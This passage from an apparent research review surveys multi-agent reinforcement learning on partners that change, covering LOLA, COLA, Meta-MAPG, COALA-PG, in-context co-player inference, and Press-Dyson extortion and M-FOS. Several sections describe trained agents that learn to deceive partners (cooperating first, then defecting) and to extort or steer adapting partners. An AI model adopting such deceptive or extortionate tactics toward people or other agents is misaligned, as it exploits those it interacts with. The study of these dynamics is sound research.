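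The partner alternated between full cooperation and full defection, and the agent had no information about when it would switch. In the main results, the partner switched every 110 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 300 steps in Fruit Gathering. Wang and colleagues also tried intervals from 50 to 200 episodes and from 100 to 500 steps. At every interval, the agent earned more than it would have by always cooperating, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected.

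An agent that beats the constant cooperator on its own score has limited how much it lost when its partner defected, and one that beats the constant defector on the combined score has cooperated some of the time. Neither result shows that adapting maximized the agent's own score, and with a scripted partner that never retaliates, it probably didn't.

Detection became less accurate as the partner switched more often. The agent needs to watch for a while to recognise a change, and by then the partner may have changed again. In Fruit Gathering, the agent moves its estimate 2% of the way towards the network's latest reading at each step. Even if that reading fell from 1 to 0 immediately, the estimate would take 35 steps to fall below one half and 114 to fall below 0.1. The reading is based on the last 50 steps, which adds to the delay. A partner that switches every 100 steps would start cooperating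 again before the agent had fully responded to its defection.

None of the deep-learning experiments discussed here quantifies how much cooperation falls when a partner changes during a mixed-motive game. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they report rewards only as curves. It is also unclear whether any of their partner switches happened within an episode. In Apple-Pear, the switches came between episodes. In Fruit Gathering, the switching interval is given in steps, and training episodes lasted at most 100 steps. A direct measurement would compare the agent's cooperation rates before and after a switch with its rates over the same period in a game where the partner never changes.

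### Swapping cooks in Overcooked

More of the tests with changing partners use Overcooked, where the players share the reward. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) prepared an agent for partner changes by including them in its training. The agent was a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and how fast they could serve soup, and the agent could tell its partner which job to do.

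In half of the training episodes, the experimenters swapped the partner at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, they always swapped at step 300 of 600, replacing a partner that was fast at one job with a partner that was fast at the other. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the swap in all three kitchens tested. The agent mostly assigned each partner to the job that partner was fast at. After the swap, the agent's memory also came to resemble that of an agent that had played with the second kind of partner from the start.

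Mon-Williams and colleagues show the fall in deliveries and the recovery only as curves. They calculated the delivery rate over a moving window of about 50 steps, which makes a sudden fall look gradual. They also didn't run the swap test on a recurrent agent trained without swaps, so it is unknown whether such an agent would have recovered too. The test is also mild because the new partner was as willing as the old one to do whatever job the agent assigned.

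*CooT* gives its agent, a transformer (the kind of network behind language models), a record of its last five episodes. The agent trained on recordings of 36 other agents, each of which had learned the best response to a particular partner, and it learned to predict what such an agent would do next. Its weights stay fixed during play, so it adapts only through the record.

Its swap test, described earlier, replaced the partner between episodes. The number of episodes before the agent did as well as it would have without a swap depended on the pair of partners and the order in which it met them:

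| Partners | First replaced by second | Second replaced by first |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps moving; stands still | 6 | 5 |
| Keeps moving; avoids dishes | 6 | 2 |
| Stands still; avoids dishes | 2 | 1 |

The five-episode record may explain the slowest recoveries. In the first episode after a swap, the record covers only the old partner, and that partner drops out of it completely only in the sixth. If the count includes the episode in which the agent recovered, the two slowest recoveries came in the sixth episode. When the agent recovered in one episode, its old behavior may already have suited the new partner.

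Choosing the length of the record involves much the same trade-off as choosing the length of MDP-CL's window. In separate tests, performance improved as the record grew to five episodes and declined beyond that. The designers attribute the decline to outdated information.

The swap test has no comparison agent, and the paper doesn't report how far the score fell. The missing comparison matters more in this kitchen because two agents trained with varied partners, but without a record of earlier episodes, might have coped with the swap just as well. With unfamiliar partners that didn't change, they averaged 40.3 and 41.1 points there, while *CooT* averaged 38.3. In a version of the same kitchen with several recipes, *CooT* scored 46.0 and the best of the other methods scored 30.2, so a swap test there would give better evidence of whether the record helps.

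Updating the network's weights during play barely helped one of the comparison agents. It continued training for 50 episodes with each new partner, and its average score over all five kitchens rose only from 56.2 to 56.3.

### Adapting before the episode ends

An agent that updates its record only between episodes cannot respond to a change until the next episode begins. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, which can respond within an episode. TALENTS learns from recorded games to predict players' actions, groups similar styles of play into types, and trains an agent to respond to each type. During play, each type predicts the partner's next move. TALENTS uses the fixed-share algorithm to raise the weight of types that predict well, and plays the response to the type with the largest weight.

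Training again used one type of partner per episode. TALENTS can follow a change because of the fixed-share step, which its designers added for use during play. To test this step, they replaced the partner at step 1,200, halfway through the episode, with one that had different preferences. They compared TALENTS with an otherwise identical version that never shared weight among the types. That version failed to recognise the new partner and earned less in the second half. The results appear only as a graph, but this is the clearest of the Overcooked comparisons because the two agents differ in a single component.

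Sharing weight mattered because the swap came halfway through the episode. As in the earlier coordination game, an agent that doesn't share weight needs about as long to overturn old evidence as it took to collect it, which here would be the whole second half. If the correct type gains 10% on the wrong one at every step, sharing 1% of the weight among five types would put the correct type ahead within about 65 steps.

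The designers also claim that with a new kind of partner, TALENTS would do no worse than the response to the most similar known type. The fixed-share guarantee does not establish this, because it limits errors in predicting the partner's moves, while the reward depends on how the agent responds to them. In one of the four kitchens, where the two cooks have strictly separate jobs, TALENTS scored lower than an agent trained directly with the original partners. The designers suggest that TALENTS had practised with too many ineffective partners there and so received too little reward to learn from.

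TALENTS and *CooT* also did well with human partners. In a study with 119 participants, TALENTS achieved higher team scores than both of its comparison agents. In another with 36 participants, *CooT* averaged 63.5 points, compared with 53.0 for the next-best agent. People often change how they play as they get used to a partner, so these are useful tests of cooperation. However, neither study controlled when participants changed their behavior, and the scores don't show whether an agent adapted to changes or was a good partner throughout.

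### When the size of the change is known

All of these agents have to discover from play that the partner has changed. Shi, Shishika and Wang (2026), in *Adapting to Changes in Agent Behavior via Finite-Depth Policy Sensitivity*, study an easier problem, in which the agent knows how much its partner has changed and needs to adjust its policy without learning from scratch. A number *κ* describes the other player's behavior, and *θ* stands for the settings of the agent's own policy. If *κ* changes by Δ*κ*, the method estimates the new best settings as

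new *θ* ≈ old *θ* + *S* Δ*κ*, where *S* = −*H*⁻¹*M*.

*H* describes how sharply the expected reward curves around the old best settings, and *M* describes how the direction of improvement shifts as *κ* changes. Suppose, for example, that the best setting is always *κ*². At *κ* = 0.5, the best setting is 0.25 and *S* is 1. If *κ* rises to 0.6, the method predicts 0.35, close to the true 0.36, but if *κ* rises to 1, it predicts 0.75 when the true value is 1. The method therefore works best for small changes, such as those from slow drift.

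Calculating *H* and *M* exactly requires following the effects of each change through the rest of the game. Shi and colleagues follow them for only a fixed number of steps and prove an upper bound on the resulting error, which shrinks as the number of steps grows. In a small game where they could calculate the exact values, the estimates became more accurate with more steps. In the larger game used to test adaptation, estimates from a single step were already useful.

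That game is a pursuit on a 20 × 20 grid. The agent controls two attackers, one of which secretly holds a key, and a defender tries to stop the key from reaching the far side. The higher *κ* is, the more the defender relies on its guess about which attacker has the key. Shi and colleagues changed *κ* by 0.2 to 0.6 in six tests. Adjusting the old policy improved the average return by 0.21 to 0.66 compared with reusing it unchanged. With further training, this advantage lasted in several tests and narrowed in others.

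The two sides in this game are adversaries, so the results are only weak evidence about cooperation. The changes happened in one step between training environments, not as drift during play. The method also requires a model of how the other player's behavior affects the game. An agent facing an unannounced change would first have to detect it and estimate its size, which would delay its response.

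### Memory, training and incentive

An agent that fails to adapt may have no memory of how its partner behaved, may never have trained on changes, or may have nothing to gain by responding. Each problem has a different remedy, but most of these experiments do not separate them:

| Experiment | Partner changes in training? | Comparison in the test of change | Reported fall after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
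| Wang and colleagues | No | Constant cooperation and constant defection | Curves only |
| Mon-Williams and colleagues | In half of episodes | None | Curves only |
| *CooT* | No | None | None |
| TALENTS | No | Same agent without weight sharing | Curves only |
| Shi and colleagues | No | Old policy unchanged; training from scratch | Only the gain from adjusting |

The claim that agents need memory has the best support. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that the current screen in Coins or Pong doesn't show how the partner behaved earlier, so an agent that sees nothing else cannot reward cooperation or punish defection. In Overcooked, Mon-Williams and colleagues tested agents that could see only their own square, with partners of varying competence, each of which stayed the same throughout. Agents with memory delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 1.08 for those without. Training with changing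 partners cannot make up for missing memory if the current situation doesn't reveal which policy the partner is following. This may partly explain why the PPO agent did worse than OPS-DeMo in the predator game.

It is less clear whether an agent with memory also needs to train with partners that change. *CooT* and TALENTS both adapted without such training, but their designers had given them other ways to stop relying on old evidence. An ordinary recurrent network has to learn when to do this. Experimenters could check whether partner swaps during training teach it by training two identical networks, one with swaps and one without, and giving both the same test.

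An agent with memory and practice still won't adapt to its partner if it gains nothing by doing so. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that an agent that couldn't influence its partner's choice of job stored less information about the partner's abilities than even an agent that had trained with only one partner. When they made the agent faster, it learned a policy that ignored the partner's abilities. Such an agent would not react if its partner were swapped, but this would be a sensible response to its rewards rather than a failure to detect the change.

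In mixed-motive games, an agent's incentives can also work against cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that giving agents memory makes lasting cooperation possible but leaves mutual defection stable too, so agents trained by self-play may still learn to defect. Cooperation is even harder to learn with a partner that alternates between unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, because defection is the best response in both phases. An agent trained with this partner to maximize its own reward would gain nothing by detecting the switches.

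A better test would use a partner that switches between tit-for-tat and constant defection, so that the best response changes too. Experimenters could train agents with and without memory against switching or fixed partners, then measure how often each agent cooperates before and after a switch. This would show how quickly the agents protect themselves when the partner starts defecting, and whether they ever try cooperating again after it returns to tit-for-tat.

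## Training experiments with partners that learn

Most of the partners so far followed scripts or policies fixed before the test, so the agent's moves could not affect what they learned.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation earned each player −1 point per round and mutual defection −2, while a lone defector got 0 and the other player −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. When both players learned independently, they ended up defecting after every outcome and averaged −1.98 points per round over 50 training runs.

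### Why independent learners end up defecting

An independent learner changes its policy in the direction that would raise its score if the partner's policy stayed the same. Suppose neither player has any memory, and the agent cooperates with probability *p* and the partner with probability *q*. With the usual payoffs, the agent's average score is 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*, which rises as *p* falls, for any *q*.

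If both players start by cooperating 50% of the time, each earns 2.25 points per round. The agent expects to earn 2.40 by cutting its own cooperation to 40%. But the partner does the same, so each earns 2.04. The agent's estimate was right for the partner's old policy, but the partner had changed that policy by the time the agent used its new one. If both keep making such cuts, each ends up earning 1 point per round.

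Players with memory could avoid mutual defection by learning tit-for-tat, but independent learners rarely do. A randomly chosen policy is, on average, no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so defection earns more early in training. As both players defect more often, they rarely reach situations where reciprocating cooperation would earn more.

### LOLA: differentiating through the partner's next step

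Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, takes the partner's next update into account. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the settings of the agent's and the partner's policies, and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected scores. An independent learner changes *θ*₁ by *δ*∇₁*V*₁, where ∇₁ is the direction in which changing *θ*₁ raises the score fastest and *δ* is the step size. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to take a step of this kind:

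Δ*θ*₂ = *η*∇₂*V*₂(*θ*₁, *θ*₂).

It therefore maximizes its score after that step, which for small steps is approximately

*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂) ≈ *V*₁ + (Δ*θ*₂)ᵀ∇₂*V*₁.

The partner's step depends on *θ*₁, because what the partner learns depends on how the agent plays. Differentiating through that step, while treating ∇₂*V*₁ as constant, gives the LOLA update:

change in *θ*₁ = *δ*∇₁*V*₁ + *δη*(∇₂*V*₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂*V*₂.

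The term *δ*∇₁*V*₁ is ordinary learning. In the added term, ∇₂*V*₁ measures how much the agent gains when the partner's policy changes, and ∇₁∇₂*V*₂ measures how the agent's policy changes the direction of the partner's learning. The added term produces shaping, in which the agent moves towards policies that lead the partner to learn what benefits the agent.

Suppose the partner cooperates at random half the time. The agent cooperates with probability *s* after the partner cooperates, and never after it defects. With the usual payoffs, the partner gains by cooperating more often if *s* is above one third, and by defecting more often if it is below. At *s* = 0.5, an independent learner lowers *s* because ∇₁*V*₁ is −0.75. Once *s* drops below one third, the partner starts learning to defect. For a LOLA agent at *s* = 0.5, both factors in the shaping term equal 3, so the total gradient is −0.75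 + 9*η*, where *η* is the step size the agent assumes for its partner. The agent raises *s* if *η* is more than about 0.083.

LOLA's shaping term can produce cooperation only if the agent remembers what the partner did and can respond to it. With these payoffs, a partner gains 2 points by defecting on a cooperator but only 1 by defecting on a defector, so an agent that cooperates unconditionally makes defection more tempting.

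### What LOLA achieved

Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 points per round when they calculated the gradients exactly, and −1.17 when they estimated them from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that the agents were playing tit-for-tat at 81% with exact gradients and 66% with estimated ones, compared with about 20% for independent learners.

They also paired different learning rules. Second-order LOLA assumes that its partner uses LOLA. The table shows what each rule earned per round:

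| Agent's learning rule | Independent partner | LOLA partner |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

LOLA earned the most with either partner, so a designer choosing among these three rules would have no reason to pick another. The comparison covers only rules that follow gradients, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary that searches more broadly could exploit a LOLA agent. In a separate tournament with learning algorithms such as WoLF, LOLA had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma.

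In Coins, independent learners took coins of either colour indiscriminately, while pairs of LOLA agents learned to take their own colour about 80% of the time. Both players were recurrent neural networks, so this is good evidence that the method can work beyond five-number policies. However, each agent could read the other's network settings. When the agents had to infer those settings from observed moves, they took their own colour about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting.

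Both players also updated their policies only after each batch of 4,000 games, so LOLA deals with a partner that changes in small, predictable steps between batches. It has no special mechanism for detecting a policy change in the middle of a game.

### The trouble with assuming a naive partner

A LOLA agent assumes that its partner learns independently. When two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong. The tandem game shows how this can hurt them. One player picks a number *x* and earns 2*x* − (*x* + *y*)², while the other picks *y* and earns 2*y* − (*x* + *y*)². Independent learners settle where *x* + *y* = 1, for a combined score of 0. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, derives where LOLA agents settle:

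*x* + *y* = (1 − 2*η* + 4*η*²) / (1 − 2*η*)².

With *η* = 0.1 the sum is 1.31 and the combined score is −0.82. As *η* approaches 0.5, the losses grow without limit. Each agent raises its own number because it predicts that its partner will respond by lowering the other one.

A modified method called Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) weakens the shaping term when it would cause this problem. Two SOS agents do better than two LOLA agents, but in Hutter's simulations a LOLA agent exploited an SOS partner. The designers of the two agents therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which choosing LOLA amounts to defecting.

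An obvious repair is to let each agent assume that its partner uses LOLA, then that the partner assumes this too, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) prove in *COLA* that if the successive updates converge, then under some further conditions the two players' assumptions match what they actually do. But the updates may not converge. In the tandem game, with an assumed step size of 1 and both numbers at zero, they are 2, 6, 14 and 30, and they keep growing.

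COLA, short for Consistent LOLA, looks directly for a pair of updates, *f*₁ and *f*₂, that satisfy

*f*₁ = *α*∇₁*V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + *f*₂)

*f*₂ = *α*∇₂*V*₂(*θ*₁ + *f*₁, *θ*₂),

where *α* is both players' step size. Each update is then the step a LOLA agent would take if it predicted the other's step correctly. COLA trains two neural networks to produce these updates by minimizing the difference between the two sides of each equation.

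In the prisoner's dilemma, every method that Willi and colleagues tested ended in mutual defection at a step size of 0.03. This fits the example above, where shaping outweighs the temptation to defect only if the assumed step is large enough. At a step size of 1, COLA came close to the best possible combined score. Willi and colleagues describe the resulting policy as a noisy relative of tit-for-tat, but elsewhere they say that COLA does not find tit-for-tat. The result is therefore stronger evidence that COLA's players cooperate than that they reliably punish defection.

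COLA still did not come close to satisfying its equations exactly in that game. At a step size of 1, its error was 1.06, compared with 381 for fourth-order LOLA. At a step size of 0.03, ordinary LOLA's error was only 0.002, compared with 0.16 for COLA, so LOLA's false assumption matters little when both players learn slowly.

Predicting the partner correctly did not solve the tandem game either. Willi and colleagues prove that consistent updates can still move the players away from *x* + *y* = 1, contradicting an earlier belief that LOLA's false assumption caused the problem. Shaping itself seems to be responsible, since each player still tries to make the other adjust.

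The danger is greater when the players want different outcomes. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Hutter found that when the players could also predict each other's moves, shaping could lead both to drive straight on and crash, the worst result for both. In Willi and colleagues' version, players using the approximate form of LOLA derived above crashed, while those using exact LOLA or COLA swerved at large step sizes. An algorithm's success in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed in games with several possible agreements that favour different players.

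### Learning how to adapt

LOLA accounts for one future learning step. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces Meta-MAPG, which accounts for several, including the agent's own. Both players play a batch of games, update their policies and repeat. Meta-MAPG searches for the starting policy that earns the agent the most reward over the whole sequence.

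The gradient for this search has three parts, which describe how the starting policy affects:

- the agent's moves in the first batch;
- the policies the agent will learn later;
- the policies the partner will learn later.

An earlier method, Meta-PG, leaves out the agent's effect on its partner's learning, in effect assuming that the partner would have learned the same things anyway. LOLA includes that effect but leaves out the agent's own later learning. Meta-MAPG includes both, and in rock-paper-scissors it did better than versions of itself with either one removed.

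Kim and colleagues compared Meta-MAPG with Meta-PG in the prisoner's dilemma. Some partners initially cooperated more than half the time and others less, and all of them then learned from play. Meta-MAPG earned a total reward of 13.77 over the chain of updates, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. With partners from a noticeably different population, the totals were 11.12 and 7.60. Meta-MAPG had access to its partners' policy settings during training. When it had to infer them, it still beat Meta-PG, but by a smaller margin.

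The agent earned these high scores by learning to cooperate at first, so that its partner would become more cooperative over its next updates, and then to defect. Partners gradually learned to defect too, and every method's scores declined. Kim and colleagues describe the agent as deceiving its partner. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent similarly accepted small losses in the first two batches in exchange for larger wins later.

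In a common-payoff game, influencing the partner's learning barely improved performance. Two programs controlled the front and back legs of a simulated running robot, and the partner had previously practised running in the wrong direction. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG performed about equally well, and both beat LOLA. The partner was already learning to increase their shared reward, so the agent did not need to give it an incentive to do so. The agent benefited from preparing its own policy for further learning.

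An agent can also predict how its partner will learn without trying to influence that learning. *Learning to Model Opponent Learning* (Davies, Tian and Wang, 2020) uses one network to summarise each episode and another to update a description of the partner between episodes. The second network is trained on the complete training histories of earlier partners, so the method can anticipate drift, whereas MDP-CL and DriftER respond only after their old model fails.

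This model predicted the partner's moves more accurately and more consistently over 15 runs than a version that did not model the partner's learning. But Davies and colleagues tested it only in Keep-Away, a game in which one player tries to keep the other from a goal. The method also needs several full training histories from partners that learn in a similar way, which an agent meeting an unfamiliar partner would not have.

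### Cooperation from a mixture of learners

LOLA and Meta-MAPG calculate how the partner's update will respond to the agent's policy. An agent could instead learn this by trial and error if its training episodes were long enough to include the partner's updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a method, COALA-PG. The agent remembers many games in a row, during which a "naive" partner, which is an independent learner, updates its policy several times.

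The difficulty is to give each move the right amount of credit. A naive partner usually learns from a batch of games played in parallel, so a move in one game slightly changes the partner's behavior in all the later ones. For a batch of *B* games, COALA-PG gives a move in one of them the credit

(1/*B*) × (later reward in the same game + reward from all *B* games in later episodes).

Suppose a cooperative move loses the agent 1 point in one of 64 games and makes the partner slightly more cooperative, which adds 0.05 points to each of the next 64. The move is worth making because it gains 3.2 points for a loss of 1. A program that tracked only one of the games would record a loss of 1 point and a gain of 0.05, and would learn to defect. Meulemans and colleagues found that groups trained without this correction, or with an earlier method called M-FOS, ended in mutual defection.

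They also used the prisoner's dilemma to study why awareness of a partner's learning leads to cooperation. In their version, mutual cooperation earns 1 point each, mutual defection earns 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while the other player loses 1. Their explanation has three steps:

1. An agent trained with naive learners learns extortion. It behaves so that the partner earns more by cooperating more, but keeps most of the benefit for itself.
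2. When two extortionate agents train together, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both become cooperative.
3. In a group that contains naive and learning-aware agents, both pressures operate at once. Naive partners make it profitable to leave mutual defection, and learning-aware partners make extortion less profitable than cooperation.

Groups containing only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. No agent updated its policy while the others observed it, so they could not learn that their behavior could change a partner's policy. The results held across 32 training runs with different random seeds.

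LOLA's success and one of its failures both depend on how closely the partner it models resembles the real one. A LOLA agent models its partner as a naive learner that starts from the partner's current policy. When the agent looks only a few updates ahead, the modeled partner still resembles the real one, and two LOLA agents cooperate. Over many updates, the modeled partner becomes much easier to shape than the real one, and Meulemans and colleagues found that two agents looking that far ahead tried to extort each other and both earned little. Their scores improved when more weight was given to the ordinary gradient, which holds the partner's current policy fixed.

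Meulemans and colleagues then trained recurrent networks that had to infer from play what kind of partner they faced. These networks extorted naive partners and cooperated with one another. The same pattern appeared in CleanUp-lite, a two-player video game in which apples grow faster when the players keep a river clean. Each player gains more by picking apples while the other cleans, and can "zap" the other to freeze it for a while.

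In this game, COALA-PG agents earned more with one another than agents trained by the comparison methods did. They also divided the cleaning more evenly and zapped less. Naive learners paired with COALA-PG agents did more than their share of the cleaning, but still earned more than when paired with the comparison agents. The results are averages over five seeds. Naive learners that started from scratch learned too slowly to be useful, so the experimenters had to prepare them differently.

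### Adapting within the game instead of between games

COALA-PG requires some players to update often while others watch. In February 2026, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether one agent could fill both roles. Their agents were sequence models, networks that predict the next item in a series from everything before it. Such a network can change its behavior during a game in response to the history of play, while its weights stay the same. This in-context adaptation might make it as open to influence as a naive learner, even though its weights change only slowly between games.

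The experiment used the same payoffs as Meulemans and colleagues. Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed policy made up of five probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had.

Weis and colleagues trained the agents in two ways. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other was their own method, Predictive Policy Improvement, or PPI. A PPI agent starts by learning to predict play from 200,000 games between random fixed policies. When it plays, it uses its own predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the value *Q* of each action. It then adjusts the probability it would otherwise have given to that action:

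new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × *Q*).

The adjustment is small. If cooperating earns 5 points more than defecting over the simulated rounds, the odds of cooperating rise by about 5%. After every 20,000 games, PPI retrains the network on all the games so far, including those played with the adjusted probabilities, so that the next adjustment starts from the improved behavior. Training has 30 such phases, for a total of 800,000 games including the initial ones.

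In results averaged over ten seeds, both kinds of agent learned to cooperate with other learners. Weis and colleagues trained PPI agents in separate steps to find out why.

The first agent trained only with partners that followed random fixed policies. Within a single game, it inferred how its partner behaved and switched to the best response. Bayesian policy reuse does the same using a list of known partner types, but this network learned to do it without one.

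They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent to play with it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by behaving so that the frozen agent's best response was to cooperate on unfair terms. The frozen agent could not learn between games, so its adaptation within each game was enough to make it exploitable. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 points per round, which is less than the 1 point from mutual cooperation but more than its partner got. An A2C extorter, playing with a frozen A2C agent, earned about 1.25.

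Finally, Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them with each other. Within each game, both became more cooperative as they responded to the other's pressure. Training reinforced this change from one game to the next until the two PPI agents were cooperating. The A2C agents also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five seeds they later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

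### Two changes that brought back defection

Weis and colleagues repeated the full experiment, changing one part at a time. In one version, they removed the random fixed policies, so agents trained only with another learner. For PPI, they also replaced the initial games with random moves. In the other version, they kept the mixture of fixed and learning partners but gave each agent, at the start, either the five probabilities of its fixed partner or a signal that its partner was a learner. Both versions ended in mutual defection with both A2C and PPI.

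Agents cooperated less when they knew more about their partners. Weis and colleagues explain that an agent that already knows its partner's policy does not need to learn about it during the game. Without that learning, the partner's moves cannot shift the agent towards cooperation.

But telling agents whom they face also lets them use one policy with fixed partners and a separate one with learners. The second policy then develops as it would if two learners trained alone, which usually leads to defection. Agents without this information have to start every game the same way, and some random partners reward cooperation, so part of the benefit of the mixture could come from habits that were useful with those partners and carried over to the learners. The separate training steps show that extortion can turn into cooperation, but not how much of the cooperation in the mixed group came about that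 way.

Weis and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, PPI training has stable end points at which no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions. Reaching such a point does not guarantee cooperation. The agents' predictions can be right about everything that happens in their games but wrong about moves they never make, so two agents that always defect could be at a stable end point.

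### Beyond two players and two actions

The prisoner's dilemma makes it unusually easy to supply varied partners. Five random numbers define a partner, and a large sample covers every policy that depends only on the previous round. In a game like Overcooked, random settings would mostly produce cooks that wander, so the designer has to train or record useful partners first. The weak result of TALENTS in one kitchen suggests that more variety is not always better in Overcooked. Weis and colleagues suggest that their approach should scale to the large models behind modern AI systems, which already adapt from context and train on varied behavior. However, their networks had only 128 hidden units and played only the prisoner's dilemma.

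Larger networks could also behave differently in the same game. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game because their small networks do not exploit the ending, but a more capable agent might. When both players know that the hundredth round is the last, defecting in that round has no later consequences, which weakens the reason to cooperate in the round before.

CleanUp-lite and Coins provide the best evidence from richer games, but the agents in both tests had more help than Weis and colleagues' agents. In CleanUp-lite, the group included specially prepared naive learners, and in Coins, the more successful LOLA agents could read each other's settings. Both games had two players. Kim and colleagues tested Meta-MAPG with three and four players, but in rock-paper-scissors, where there is nothing to cooperate on, and its scores fell as players were added.

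The studies by Meulemans and Weis come from the same team at Google and share several authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups would be. The A2C results make independent replication more important, since agents that cooperate at one point in training may later stop.

None of these experiments tested a partner that abruptly switches policy during a game. In Weis and colleagues' training, a fixed partner kept its five probabilities for all 100 rounds, and a learning partner changed its behavior only in response to what had happened so far. An agent trained this way might become as slow to reconsider a familiar partner as the Overcooked agents that meet one partner per episode. Replacing a cooperative fixed policy with a defecting one at round 50 would be a simple test of this.

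## How an adapting agent can be steered or exploited

An agent that reliably moves to the best response gives its partner some control over what it does. A partner that knows how the agent adapts can predict the agent's response to each policy, then pick the policy whose response suits the partner best. In the game of chicken, the partner only has to drive straight every time. The agent's best response is to swerve, so an agent that adapts more reliably is more likely to get the worse outcome. Weis and colleagues trained extortioners that used the same kind of leverage on agents that adapted within a game.

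### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

With the usual payoffs, a partner gains nothing by always defecting against an adapting agent, because the agent learns to defect too and both earn 1 point per round. Playing tit-for-tat can earn the partner 3. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found policies that earn more than 3. A player using one of these "extortion" policies remembers only the previous round, yet over a long game it enforces

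extortioner's average − 1 = *χ* × (agent's average − 1),

where *χ* is the extortion factor. If *χ* is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much as the agent does, compared with the 1 point each would get from mutual defection.

The extortioner can calculate its probability of cooperating from the previous round's payoffs. It takes its own gain over 1 point, subtracts three times the agent's gain over 1 point, and divides the result by 26. It then adds this number to 1 if it cooperated in the previous round, or to 0 if it defected. Any divisor of 13 or more would work.

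| Previous round | Extortioner's gain minus 3 × agent's gain | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 − 6 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 85% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 − 12 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 50% |
| Only the agent cooperated | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 27% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0% |

Over a long game, the changes in the extortioner's probability of cooperating must average to zero, because that probability stays between 0 and 1. The changes are proportional to the numbers in the middle column, so those must average to zero too. The extortioner's average gain is therefore three times the agent's, whatever the agent does. Press and Dyson show that the agent can't escape this by remembering more rounds or by changing its policy quickly.

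The agent can still choose how much both players earn:

| Agent's policy | Agent's points per round | Extortioner's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Tit-for-tat does badly because the extortioner sometimes defects after mutual cooperation. The agent copies the defection, and eventually both defect in the same round, after which neither cooperates again. The agent does best by always cooperating, although the extortioner then cooperates in only 7 of every 11 rounds. Press and Dyson simulated an agent that adjusted its policy in small steps that each raised its own score, while playing an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the agent ended up giving the extortioner the highest score it could get, 3.94, and earned 1.59 itself. They did not prove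 that this always happens.

An agent that refuses to cooperate gives up 0.91 points per round compared with full cooperation, and the extortioner loses 2.73. Refusing could be worthwhile if it persuades the extortioner to accept equal terms, because the agent would then earn 3 points per round instead of 1.91. It would recover the points lost in fifty rounds of refusal after about 42 rounds of fair cooperation. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. But if the extortioner has fixed its policy and, in their words, "gone to lunch", refusing achieves nothing.

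A related type of policy sets the agent's score directly. Suppose the partner cooperates 80% of the time after mutual cooperation, 40% after a round in which only one player cooperated, and 20% after mutual defection. The agent then averages exactly 2 points per round, whatever it does. Other policies of this type can hold the agent to any score between 1 and 3. The partner can switch between them to raise the agent's score when the agent behaves as the partner wants and lower it otherwise. An agent that learns only from its score would then be following an incentive the partner created. The partner has to switch slowly because it needs many rounds to see how the agent is behaving.

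### A program that learns to exploit learners

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, built a program, M-FOS, that discovered by trial and error the extortion Press and Dyson had derived mathematically. M-FOS treats a whole game as a single move in a larger game. After each game, the other player updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own next policy. Training rewards M-FOS for its total score over 100 such games, so it can raise that total by accepting a low score now if that makes the other player more cooperative later.

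The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments, with −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection:

| Other player | M-FOS's score | Other player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| Another M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

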